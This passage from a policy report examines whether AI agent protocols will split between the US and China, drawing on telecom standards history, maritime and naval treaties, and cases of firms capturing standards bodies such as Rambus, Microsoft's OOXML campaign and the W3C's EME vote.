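China's plan to make identity codes compulsory for agents is more like WAPI than like a new message format. Foreign developers would probably respond as Apple did, by supporting the Chinese system in China and their usual one elsewhere.

Third-generation (3G) mobile networks split into competing standards. European and Japanese companies backed W-CDMA through 3GPP, a partnership formed in 1998. American and Korean companies mostly backed CDMA2000 through a rival partnership, and China proposed TD-SCDMA. The ITU accepted all three. In January 2009 China licensed each of its three large operators to use a different one, so a phone made for one network often couldn't use another's 3G service.

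The camps came together on the next generation of networks. In November 2008 Qualcomm, the main company behind CDMA2000, dropped its own successor to that standard and supported 3GPP's 4G standard, LTE, which included a version for the type of radio spectrum China Mobile used. By 2018 3GPP had written a single 5G standard for the whole world. The split lasted roughly a decade and ended when everybody had to buy new equipment anyway.

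New IP, a Chinese proposal for a new core internet protocol, never got far enough to cause a split. Huawei, two Chinese telecom operators and China's industry ministry proposed it at the ITU in September 2019, arguing that uses such as holograms needed it. Critics feared it would give governments more control over users. The IETF replied in March 2020 that it had seen no evidence that existing protocols couldn't meet these needs, and the ITU never adopted the plan.

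These cases suggest that a rival format rarely lasts when manufacturers want to sell everywhere. But governments can still ban a supplier that follows the shared standard. In July 2020 Britain announced that its operators must remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027, although that equipment follows the same 3GPP standard as Nokia's.

### How export controls disrupted standards meetings

A legal ban can also stop engineers from writing a common format. The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List on 16 May 2019, so companies needed a licence to give Huawei any technology covered by US export rules. Huawei's engineers often attended standards meetings, so explaining a technical idea there could have required a licence.

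*Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, a July 2024 rule from the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes what followed. Six days after the listing, the bureau temporarily allowed American companies to keep working on 5G standards alongside Huawei. In June 2020 it let them share some low-level technology with Huawei inside recognised standards organisations. But American firms stopped sharing information because other listed companies also attended these meetings, and standards bodies began to see the US as a poor place to meet.

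A second fix, in September 2022, extended the permission to many other listed companies. CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* describes it as a response to firms' fear of breaking the law by accident. *Department of Commerce Gives Industry What it asked for* concluded that most standards bodies could now let any listed company participate fully. This was too optimistic, because since June 2020 the government had added more than 400 entities to the list under provisions that the new permission didn't cover. One organisation told the Bureau of Industry and Security that its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

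The 2024 rule lets companies share low-level technology, and some encryption technology, to develop, apply or test a standard that is public or that they intend to publish, regardless of who is present. This exemption doesn't cover more sensitive technology or lift Treasury sanctions.

American officials took five years to fix this unintended side effect. They decided that keeping American engineers away was a greater security risk than letting them take part, because other countries would write the standards without them. Agent protocols are less exposed to this problem than 5G was, since developers do much of the work on MCP and A2A in public, and US export rules generally don't apply to published information. The exemption for standards work matters more for private meetings and confidential tests of unreleased products.

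### Formats are converging faster than identity systems

There is little sign so far that agents are splitting across different formats. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared protocols by their downloads, code changes and GitHub stars (a rough measure of developers' interest) as of 19 November 2026. It found that communication between agents had largely converged on A2A, and access to tools on MCP.

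No study appears to have measured protocol use by country. Download counts would be a poor guide because many Chinese developers use domestic mirror sites, and the original site doesn't count those downloads. Better evidence comes from individual companies. Huawei and Tencent have chosen A2A for their assistants, and an Alibaba engineer said at the IETF's July meeting in Vienna that Alibaba was deploying MCP. In October the Agentic AI Foundation announced Alibaba's OpenSandbox, which gives agents isolated environments to run in, alongside a project from OpenAI, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

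Engineers from rival countries also presented the Vienna proposal together. According to the IETF's draft minutes, in which affiliations are provisional, people from Nokia, China Mobile and Huawei jointly explained the use cases and warned that agents would fragment without shared protocols. People from Cisco and Alibaba presented the plan for combining voice, text and bulk data in one conversation. This is good evidence that network companies still cooperate across the geopolitical divide, but weaker evidence about AI developers, since the leading American ones were not among the proponents.

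Some other Chinese proposals at the IETF are harder to interpret. *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from China Telecom and other Chinese institutions, proposes "agent gateways" that register and authenticate agents, a different job from translating between protocols. Sun and colleagues also use such gateways, and two parts of their design, the "Agent Domain" and the "Interconnection Services Domain", have nearly the same names as parts of GB/Z 185. Their design may be an early example of the push abroad that SESEC expects. If the IETF adopted it, formats would converge on something closer to China's, but Chinese companies could use it at home even without the IETF's approval.

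Agent identity systems look much more likely to split. According to 第一财经, China had issued just over 2,000 identity codes by late July, few for a country with so many agents. But *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the system is meant to cover all AI agents.

Outside China, no identity system for agents has become the standard, and Edwards found many competing approaches. The most downloaded, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, shows which agent is making a request but not whom it acts for or what that person authorised. Edwards runs two companies in this field, so he has a reason to stress the gap, but NIST's work on agent identity is also at an early stage. Even if China's registries were open to foreign identities, it isn't clear which system's identities they would recognise.

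### Chips, data and pressure to choose sides

Chip controls are weak evidence that agent protocols will split. They affect what it costs to run an agent, but an agent on a Huawei chip can send the same A2A message as one on an Nvidia chip. *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (García-Herrero, 2026) argues that governments can isolate hardware supply chains, but that software crosses borders too easily for a complete split.

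US companies offer Chinese AI models to their customers even though the US government restricts its own use of some of them. In October the government ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. Microsoft had already offered a DeepSeek model to its cloud customers, and Amazon's cloud business began offering a model from another Chinese developer, Zhipu, the same month. People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet, has a reason to emphasise such cooperation, but customers can in fact buy these products.

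The DeepSeek order also covers what agencies use, but apparently not which agents theirs communicate with. An agency buying office chairs might not know that the seller's agent runs on DeepSeek, because A2A lets agents keep their internals private. Better identity systems would help the shop find out who owns the factory and would make bans on contact easier to enforce.

US and Chinese data rules allow ordinary cross-border purchases. Since April 2025 a US Justice Department rule has barred or restricted deals that give Chinese companies bulk sensitive data, such as financial data on more than 10,000 Americans. The rule exempts data that people share in the normal course of buying goods. In March 2024 China exempted the personal data needed for cross-border shopping from its main procedures for approving data exports. The lamp order could go ahead under both countries' rules. A Chinese company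 that offered personal agents to millions of Americans and kept their bank records in China would find it much harder to comply.

Pressure on other countries is more worrying. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) cites a Reuters report on a draft American letter to dozens of governments. The letter would exclude them from a US-led AI coalition if they also joined China's framework. It is about coalitions, not protocols, but a similar demand about identity systems could force a factory in Malaysia to choose between American and Chinese customers.

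The most likely result over the next few years is a mostly shared message format, separate identity systems, and bans on dealing with particular companies. The first lamp order would then depend more on whether the shop could verify the factory than on whether their agents could exchange messages.

### Events that would change this forecast

| | Evidence of divergence | Evidence of convergence |
|---|---|---|
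| **Formats** | Huawei and Tencent replace A2A with a Chinese protocol, and no gateway connects the two | American and Chinese products pass the same compatibility tests |
| **Identity** | China makes its codes compulsory and gives foreign agents no practical way to get one | A Chinese registry and a foreign one accept each other's identities |
| **Law** | The US or China forbids businesses to connect their agents to the other country's | Both governments confirm in writing that routine deals between agents are lawful |

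Compulsory codes alone would be weak evidence of a split, because foreign companies might get them as easily as they get a Chinese web address. The conditions for getting one would matter more, such as whether a foreign company needed a Chinese partner, as it did for WAPI, and what information it had to hand over.

Products deserve more weight than announcements as evidence of whether protocols are splitting, since Edwards found that the most heavily announced specifications were often not the most widely used. Researchers could get better evidence by using real agents to place the same small order across the border every few months and recording the step at which it fails.

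## Could states settle the rules by treaty?

A treaty could give the shop's agent in Texas and the factory's agent in Shenzhen the same duties, although the two businesses answer to different governments. States already do this for ships. Under the 1972 collision regulations (COLREG), ships of every flag follow the same rules when they meet, and more than 160 states have joined the convention that contains them.

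### Who gives way at sea

Suppose a cargo ship is heading north and a tanker heading west approaches from its right. Under Rule 15, a ship that has the other on its right must give way and, if possible, avoid passing in front. The cargo ship slows down or turns to pass behind the tanker. The tanker keeps its course and speed so that the cargo ship's officers can predict where it will be. At night, the officers can apply the rule by looking at the tanker's lights. Ships carry a red light on the left and a green one on the right, so a red light to the officers' right means they must give way.

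If the cargo ship fails to act, Rule 17 lets the tanker turn to avoid a collision. *The New Rules of the Road*, from the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that ships' masters who answered questionnaires overwhelmingly wanted more freedom for the ship with the right of way.

Giving way might cost the cargo ship $100 in fuel and time. If ignoring the tanker carried a one in 1,000 chance of a $10 million collision, the expected loss would be $10,000. Most ships therefore have a good reason to follow the rule even without an inspector on board.

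The convention could take effect only after at least 15 states with 65% of the world's merchant fleet had joined. That took from October 1972 to July 1977. Amendments are easier because silence counts as consent. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopts a change by a two-thirds majority, and it takes effect unless more than a third of the member states object by a deadline. A state that objects doesn't have to follow the change. IMO (1981), for example, gave states until June 1982 to object to amendments that would start in June 1983. All seven rounds of amendments up to 2013 took 18 to 25 months from adoption to taking effect, according to the dates in IMO's *COLREG*.

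The country that registers a ship enforces the IMO's rules, and coastal states can act in their own waters. The IMO itself can't fine a ship. In the US, the regulations have effect "as if enacted by statute", according to the text that PocketLaw reproduces. Courts also use them to decide who pays after a collision. Since 2016 the IMO has audited whether states meet their obligations. Shipowners can still register in a country with lax enforcement, so ports inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones.

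There is some evidence that rules of this kind work. According to a study cited by IMO, there were 60 collisions in the Dover Strait between 1956 and 1960, but only 16 twenty years later, after one-way traffic lanes were introduced. Collisions rose sharply in areas without such lanes, so better radar alone probably doesn't explain the fall.

### How two hostile navies kept an agreement

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and their aircraft made threatening passes. The US proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union didn't accept until November 1970. Smith explains in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs then needed just two nine-day sessions because they kept the talks practical and away from politics.

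The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. The Federation of American Scientists lists its main terms. Neither side may simulate attacks on the other's ships, and surveillance ships must keep a safe distance. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and the two sides meet every year to discuss them.

The agreement has no court and no fines, but both navies kept using it when relations were bad. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US accused Soviet forces of six violations in eight days, according to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022). American officials considered postponing the annual meeting, but a legal adviser persuaded them that it was the place to seek redress. They went to Moscow and skipped the lavish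 social events. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at these meetings. The Americans had also changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

Each navy could harass the other in return, which probably helped. Air University's review of a book by Winkler reports that incidents became much rarer and less serious after 1972. But Naval Historical Foundation (2018) counts more than 300 reportable incidents since then between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships off Crimea, in coastal waters that the agreement didn't cover.

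### Aviation's published exceptions

Aviation rules leave more room for countries to differ. A 1944 treaty lets the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, adopt technical standards without a new treaty each time. In April 1948, the council adopted the first standards on how aircraft should fly, according to ICAO's *Rules of the Air*.

A country that departs from a standard must notify ICAO immediately, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*. FAA's *GEN 1.7* lists where US rules differ from ICAO's, including in some definitions for pilots of remotely controlled aircraft. Over the high seas, however, everyone must follow ICAO's rules of the air.

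A treaty on agents could use the same method. One country might require sellers to honour a firm offer until it expires, while another gives notice of an exception for offers with an obvious pricing error. Pilots have to study long lists of such differences, but the shop's agent could check the differences for the factory's country in a fraction of a second before accepting an offer.

### Do AI agents meet the same conditions?

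These agreements worked because each side could see much of what the other did, both wanted to avoid a crash, every ship or aircraft had a known operator, and governments could punish operators under their control. These conditions hold only partly for AI agents.

A treaty would work better for offers, deliveries and records than for secrecy or good faith, because breaches are easier to detect. Other ships can see a ship turn on radar, and a customer can tell when a box is late, but an agent that leaks a budget may leave no trace.

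The people and companies that agents act for sometimes share an interest in avoiding an accident. If two companies' agents keep passing a task back and forth, or thousands of agents overload a payment system, everyone involved loses. A common rule could prevent this, just as it would have helped the simulated cars that pulled over in opposite directions for an ambulance. But a courier that saves $20 by delivering late gains at the shop's expense, without causing an accident that would also hurt the courier.

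Governments also need a shared interest. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against modelling a US–China deal on the US–Soviet one, partly because Washington and Moscow both wanted free navigation, while the US and China interpret the law of the sea in opposite ways. A shared interest is probably easier to find in commerce, because both countries have businesses that buy and businesses that sell. But China sells far more goods to the US than it buys from it, so it may prefer rules that favour sellers.

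Operators of AI agents are harder to identify than operators of ships. A large ship keeps the same IMO number for life, even if its name or flag changes. An agent can easily reappear under a new name, so the duties should fall on the business that runs it.

That business could also move to a country with weak enforcement, as some shipowners do. The customer's country could then act against foreign businesses that sell there, as ports act against foreign ships that dock. For example, it could make payment companies stop serving a seller that repeatedly ignored judgments against it. This would be difficult if the seller also accepted payments that no company controls.

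### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Apart from the WTO agreement on technical barriers and the ITU's standards work, five international efforts bear most directly on AI agents:

| Agreement or forum | Main purpose | Dealings between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe's AI convention | Protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law | No provision |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assessing research on AI's benefits and risks | Not named in its mandate, but it could study them |
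| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion among governments and others | Not named in its mandate |
| Network of national AI institutes | Improving methods for testing AI | Joint tests have covered agents, but mainly one at a time |
| US–China AI dialogue | Discussing risks and benefits, with a channel for incidents | Not mentioned in the announcements |

The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty among them. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Countries that join must have measures to tell people, where appropriate, that they are dealing with an AI system. Like the similar rule in the AI Act, this does little for a car buyer whose assistant talks to the seller for them.

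The national institutes have done the most relevant technical work. In 2025 several of them tested, in multiple languages, whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud. They could extend such tests to agents from different developers, but their network can't make anyone act on the results.

The US and China held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, their presidents agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House reported that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still used the term "AI".

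*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) reported on 11 November that the US Treasury secretary had announced the launch. Six days later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel. The governments might one day use it to warn each other about agents that attack a bank, but they would hardly use it for a complaint about a late delivery of lamps.

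Two older UN treaties are more useful for the lamp order, although neither was written for AI. The 1980 convention on international sales of goods, which the US and China have joined, applies to sales between businesses unless they opt out. If the lamps arrive late, the shop can generally claim its foreseeable losses. A 2005 convention on electronic contracts protects contracts between automated systems, much as US state laws do, but far fewer countries have joined it.

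The sales convention shows that the US and China can agree on who bears a commercial loss. However, it doesn't cover most consumer purchases or a courier's services.

### A treaty that fixes duties and delegates details

*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) proposes borrowing from maritime law. Ships broadcast their identity, position and speed, and the paper proposes making agents similarly visible through registries, unique IDs and central incident reports. It also cites states' duties to cooperate under the law of the sea, and suggests the Council of Europe's convention as a starting point. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* adds continuous monitoring and automatic containment, because people may react too slowly to stop a failure that spreads between agents.

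Public tracking suits ships better than bargaining agents. Sharing a ship's position helps other ships avoid it, but publishing agents' offers would reveal the car buyer's budget and help dealerships collude. So a registry should publish who runs an agent but keep its deals private. Tracking also fails where operators most want to hide, since ships that evade sanctions often switch off their transmitters.

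Slow ratification is a serious objection to any treaty. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea dates from 1982 but took effect only in 1994, and the US has never ratified it. The Incidents at Sea agreement avoided this problem because it didn't need a vote in the US Senate. An agreement on AI agents could also start without a Senate vote, though a later president could abandon it more easily than a treaty.

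Negotiators may also settle for vague wording. In 1972 the Soviet Union wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the US insisted on general rules of conduct. The U.S. Naval Institute describes the result in 2016, when two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low and close past an American destroyer, and suggests that fixed distances may now make sense. A rule that "agents must deal fairly" would cause similar arguments, and more of them than a rule that "a seller must honour a firm offer until it expires".

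Technology may also change faster than states can amend a treaty. Even the IMO's quick amendment procedure takes longer than A2A took to reach a stable version. The best solution is to put only lasting duties in the treaty and leave the details to a technical body. The IMO already does this with traffic lanes. Rule 10 of the collision regulations governs how ships must behave in a lane, while an IMO committee decides where the lanes go and can move them without amending the convention.

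| | Ships | Possible treaty on agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty in the treaty** | Cross a traffic lane as nearly as possible at a right angle | Honour a firm offer until it expires |
| **Delegated detail** | Where each lane runs | How agents write offers, IDs and logs |
| **Who updates the detail** | An IMO committee | A body such as the IETF or ISO |
| **Who enforces the duty** | The ship's country, with help from coastal states and ports | The seller's country, with help from the customer's |

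Delegation wouldn't help if a duty itself became outdated. A rule that assumed every agent had one principal, for instance, would need an amendment if agents commonly acted for several at once. As with EU law, the treaty itself would also have to settle who pays for a late delivery.

### How well would a treaty do?

Governments can claim to represent everyone in their countries, including people who never use an agent, but the car buyer would have very little influence over a negotiation. A country that joined late would also have to accept a text others wrote. Negotiators could widen the discussion with questionnaires like those sent to ships' masters, as long as they asked customers as well as developers.

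A treaty would probably be the slowest option. The US and Soviet navies spent only 18 days in formal talks, but more than four years passed between the American invitation and the signing of their agreement. Governments could save time by agreeing on one or two duties first, such as honouring firm offers and keeping records of them.

Companies could not vote on rules set by treaty, and the rules could be amended without every country's consent, as they can at the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Companies could still influence the rules through governments. For example, a private firm in Virginia runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry, and its staff have represented the country at the IMO.

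A treaty could reach further than any national law, and it could help with the trust split by requiring countries to recognise one another's agent IDs. But a treaty without the US or China would miss many of the most important developers, and requiring both to join before it took effect would give each a veto.

Enforcement would vary from country to country. A government may be reluctant to punish its own exporters for breaking promises to foreigners, and although an international audit can embarrass that government, it won't get the shop compensated. The treaty should therefore let the shop bring a small claim online and require the factory's country to enforce the decision.

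## How do dominant firms gain control of standards, and who is left out?

A rich company can take control of a standards body, often without breaking any rules, even though most bodies have rules meant to prevent it. For example, ISO gives each country one vote, and the IETF has no members.

Suppose a large courier company wants the standard to define "agree" to mean only that its agent will try to deliver by Friday. The company could send more people to meetings than anyone else, get one of them appointed editor, or rely on other developers to copy its popular agent. It could also hide a patent, recruit friendly voters, or move the work to a standards body where it has more influence.

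### Attendance, editing, market share and venue

A company with offices in several countries can join the national standards body in each, so its employees can sit in different national delegations to JTC 21, the committee writing the EU's AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes an expert who saw people from seven countries voice much the same opinion, and then realised they all had the same line manager.

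Membership fees matter less than the time needed to take part in the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. A company that pays for three of those five can strongly influence the text, even if the committee has a hundred other members.

An editor has a further advantage, because everyone else has to argue for changes to the editor's wording. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and also became JTC 21's editor for the European work on the same subject. American companies pushed for the EU to adopt the ISO text, and the dispute delayed the European standard by more than a year. The Commission eventually rejected the ISO text, so the editor's post did not give Microsoft control of the European standard.

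A company with a dominant product may not need the editor's post to shape a standard, since other developers have to work with its product whatever the standard requires. Microsoft's spreadsheet program Excel, for example, wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. When Microsoft proposed its document format as a standard, the draft required other programs to copy the mistake so that dates in old spreadsheets would still match.

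Companies can also move work to another venue. Consumer groups and trade unions have a guaranteed place in European standards work but not in ISO's, so they can lose that place when a topic moves to ISO. If shops won a strict definition of "agree" at ISO, AI developers could write a looser one in their own consortium and build their agents to that one instead.

### How Rambus hid its patents

Rambus designs memory technology and licenses it to chip makers. In 1992 it joined JEDEC, the group in which those chip makers agree on standards for computer memory. While its staff attended meetings, Rambus amended its patent applications to cover features that other members were discussing, and didn't tell them. JEDEC put four of the features into its standards, and Rambus left in 1996. It began demanding royalties around 2000, after chip makers had built their factories and products around those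 standards.

The timing made the patents much more valuable. Suppose a memory chip sells for $4 and an alternative to Rambus's feature would have cost 2 cents more per chip. Before JEDEC chose the feature, Rambus could have charged at most 2 cents, because chip makers would otherwise have picked the alternative. If switching after the choice would cost 20 cents per chip, Rambus could charge almost that much. In reality, it charged 3.5% for one type of memory, which comes to 14 cents on a $4 chip.

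The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled in 2006 that Rambus had illegally gained a monopoly by deceiving JEDEC. It then capped Rambus's royalties at 0.5% or less for three years and allowed none after that. But a federal appeals court overturned the ruling in April 2008.

The FTC had found that if Rambus had been honest, JEDEC would either have chosen different technology or made Rambus promise reasonable royalties. In the first case, Rambus's deception kept competing technologies out of the standard, which would be an antitrust violation. In the second, the deception only let Rambus charge more, and the court held that deceiving customers into paying a higher price does not by itself harm competition. The FTC therefore had to rule out the second possibility, and it had not. The court also doubted that JEDEC's vague rules had required Rambus to disclose the patent applications.

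European regulators got more by negotiating. In 2009 Rambus agreed that for five years it would charge no royalties on the two older types of memory and at most 1.5% on newer ones.

Agent protocols have some protection against this. A2A's open-source licence includes a patent licence from everyone who contributes to the code. But a company that mostly listened while others made proposals, as Rambus did, would not have licensed its patents to A2A users, because it would have contributed no code. The W3C addresses this by requiring companies that join a working group to license any patents essential to its standard for free, even if they never proposed anything, unless they opt out early.

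### Microsoft and the votes on OOXML

In May 2006 ISO members unanimously approved OpenDocument (ODF), a document format that competed with Microsoft Office's. Some governments wanted to buy only software that used open standards, so Microsoft risked losing public contracts. Microsoft took its own format, Office Open XML (OOXML), to the industry group Ecma, which submitted it to ISO and IEC's joint technology committee in December 2006 for fast-track approval.

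Over the next several months, the number of countries with a vote on the committee rose from 30 to 41, according to Computerworld's *Critics*. The newcomers included Cyprus, Jamaica, Lebanon and Côte d'Ivoire. Nine of the 11 voted for OOXML in September 2007, one voted against it and one abstained.

Sweden's committee grew even faster. *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007) reports that it went from 9 voting members to 34 in two weeks and that 23 of the companies that joined were Microsoft partners. The committee then backed OOXML by 25 votes to 6, with 3 abstentions, according to *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (The Register, 2007).

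A Microsoft employee emailed two partners, asking them to join the Swedish standards institute's vote on OOXML and mentioning marketing activities and extra support. Microsoft's *Open XML* acknowledges the email but says the employee withdrew it within hours. It adds that IBM phoned companies to recruit votes against OOXML and that Google also joined late. Google (2007) openly supported ODF, which its own products used. The Swedish institute cancelled the vote and abstained, apparently because one member had voted twice, though BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) found conflicting explanations.

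OOXML had to pass ISO's usual two voting tests, which ignore abstentions. It failed both in September 2007 (ISO statement in Cover Pages, *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard*, 2007) and passed both in March 2008 (ISO, 2008).

| | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee members voting yes** | 17 | 24 |
| **Committee members voting no** | 15 | 8 |
| **Committee members abstaining** | 9 | 9 |
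| **Yes share (at least 66.7% needed)** | 53% | 75% |
| **Yes share without the 11 newcomers** | 36% | 73% |
| **No share among all countries (at most 25% allowed)** | 26% | 14% |

Without the newcomers, OOXML would therefore still have failed the first vote and passed the second. It passed because existing members changed sides. BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* (2008) counts ten countries that switched to yes. Some may have switched because the text had improved. But Norway's technical committee protested against the country's yes vote and asked ISO to annul it.

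The review between the two votes was also rushed. Countries had sent 3,500 comments, which came to just over 1,000 separate issues once duplicates were removed. Delegates had five days in Geneva to deal with them, or about 2.4 minutes per issue with eight hours of meetings a day, so they discussed the main issues and voted on the rest without discussion.

Most of the newcomers lost interest after the first vote. Updegrove, a lawyer who campaigned for open standards, found in *Name’n and Shame’n Where the Credit is Due* that eight of the 11 skipped a later ballot in ISO's subcommittee on document formats. The subcommittee needed half its members to vote, so the absences kept it from getting much done. Rick Jelliffe, a specialist in document formats, replied that another 11 countries that had joined in the previous year or so had never voted on other drafts either. Of those, five had opposed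 OOXML and five had supported it. His figures suggest that both sides attracted countries that cared about only one issue.

A large AI developer could recruit voters in the same way, because thousands of its business customers could join national committees. Microsoft's experience suggests that such a campaign is easy to spot in one country's committee but much harder to prove when a government or standards body changes its position.

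### Who writes the EU's AI standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to find out who sits on JTC 21, which doesn't publish its members' employers. It searched LinkedIn for people who claimed to be involved, or whom others described as involved, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources. It found 143 people:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
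| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

The group added the first two rows and concluded that business interests hold a 55% majority. It campaigns against corporate lobbying and argues that companies are using standards to weaken the AI Act, so it had a reason to count consultants as business. Counting them this way is often fair, since consultants don't have to reveal their clients, but some may work for public bodies.

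The list was also incomplete. The Commission said there were more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, the list left out 57 of them, and the business share would be between 39% (if none of the 57 came from business) and 68% (if all of them did).

The European Commission later cited a survey from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission gave no breakdown, and "independents" may include some of the consultants whom the campaigners counted as business. In January 2025 the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still in the majority.

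National delegations vote on the standards, and civil society is even weaker in them. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 2 of the 89 members of Britain's AI committee came from civil society, as did about 4% of France's. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader has to present the position its committee agreed on, but can choose how forcefully to argue for it.

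### What an attendance list shows

The IETF publishes attendance lists for its meetings. The list for the July 2026 session on agent protocols has 368 names, 328 of them with an affiliation. Huawei had 31 people there, plus five from Futurewei, its American research company. Cisco had 17, China Mobile 16, and Ericsson and Nokia nine each. Together, these companies accounted for more than a quarter of the attendees who stated an affiliation.

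Google had three people on the list, Anthropic two and OpenAI one. The only consumer organisation, Consumers International, had one. Network equipment makers outnumbered both the companies that build the leading agents and the users' representatives.

The attendance list doesn't show who influenced the session. Forty people left their affiliation blank, and a consultant can name her own firm without naming the client who pays her. Nor does the list record who spoke, who left after five minutes or how anyone voted in the shows of hands. A company with 31 people in the room may have had less influence on the plan than one respected engineer. Bucknall and colleagues note that people from a handful of companies proposed many of the internet's key protocols, which is better evidence of influence than attendance.

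### Africa, Latin America and South Asia

Only nine people on the IETF's list named an organisation in Africa, Latin America or South Asia: four in Brazil, four in India and one in Nigeria. Three of the Brazilian affiliations were with the same university, and two of the Indian ones were with local branches of Huawei and Nokia. These three countries have nearly a quarter of the world's people but accounted for less than 3% of the stated affiliations.

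No standards body appears to publish comparable figures for its AI work by region. ISO lists the countries on its AI committee, and the voting members include India and Kenya, but the list doesn't show whether a country sends ten engineers to every meeting or one official to an occasional vote. The OOXML newcomers, for example, were also full members. Better measures would be how many drafts and comments each region submits and how many of its comments change the text.

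Who writes a standard can affect what it allows. Many people in Kenya pay by M-Pesa, a mobile phone service, and don't have a bank card. If the engineers who write a payment format for agents all use cards, they may require a card token for every purchase without meaning to exclude anyone. An agent shopping for a Kenyan without a card then couldn't buy anything.

Taking part doesn't guarantee much influence either. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval of OOXML, and ISO and IEC rejected all four appeals in August 2008. *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* quotes a Brazilian delegate who had spent a year on the work and now wanted developing countries to set up their own standards institution. According to Internet News' *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision* (2008), six ISO members then questioned whether ISO was still relevant. Countries that feel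 excluded from agent standards may turn to rival ones.

### Defaults that cost users money

The car buyer never sees the rules that her assistant follows, so she is unlikely to object to one that costs her money.

Defaults matter a lot here because most people never change them. In 2022 Google paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in Safari, although users can switch in a few seconds.

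Suppose a standard for online marketplaces has a field for the most a buyer is willing to pay, and agents fill it in unless the user objects. Suppose also that sellers who see this figure charge an average of $3 more. If a marketplace handles 10 million purchases a year and 90% of buyers keep the default, buyers pay an extra $27 million. With a 10% commission, the marketplace gets $2.7 million of this, and it could earn more by charging sellers to see the field. If agents instead kept the figure private unless the user chose to share it, and only 10% of buyers shared it, buyers would pay an extra $3 million.

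A rule about which agents a site may refuse can have a similar effect. Suppose a pair of headphones costs $90 on a large marketplace and $80 at a small shop. An agent that checks both saves its user $10. But if the standard lets the marketplace refuse agents that compare prices elsewhere, the developer may drop the comparison so that its users can still shop there. The user then pays $90, and the marketplace keeps its commission. Large shopping sites already contest agents' access. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users.

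Sharing a budget by default can save time, and a marketplace may have good reasons to block agents that overload its servers. But a committee of marketplaces and AI developers would hear those arguments much more often than those of buyers.

### The vote on copy protection

A seat on the committee may not be enough to change a standard, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, found at the W3C. In 2012 Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which let a web page play copy-protected video. The page passes the encrypted video to a closed module in the browser, and the module gets a key and decrypts it. The W3C would standardise only the connection between the page and the module.

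The EFF joined the W3C in 2013 and argued against standardizing EME. In the US and many other countries, it can be illegal to bypass copy protection even for an otherwise lawful purpose. The EFF worried that companies would use these laws against researchers looking for security flaws or people adapting videos for disabled viewers. As a compromise, it offered to accept EME if W3C members promised not to sue anyone who bypassed it for a lawful reason. The W3C did not adopt the compromise.

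Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's director, approved EME in July 2017. The EFF gathered enough support from other members to force a vote on his decision, and lost by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. The W3C published the standard on 18 September, and the EFF resigned the same day.

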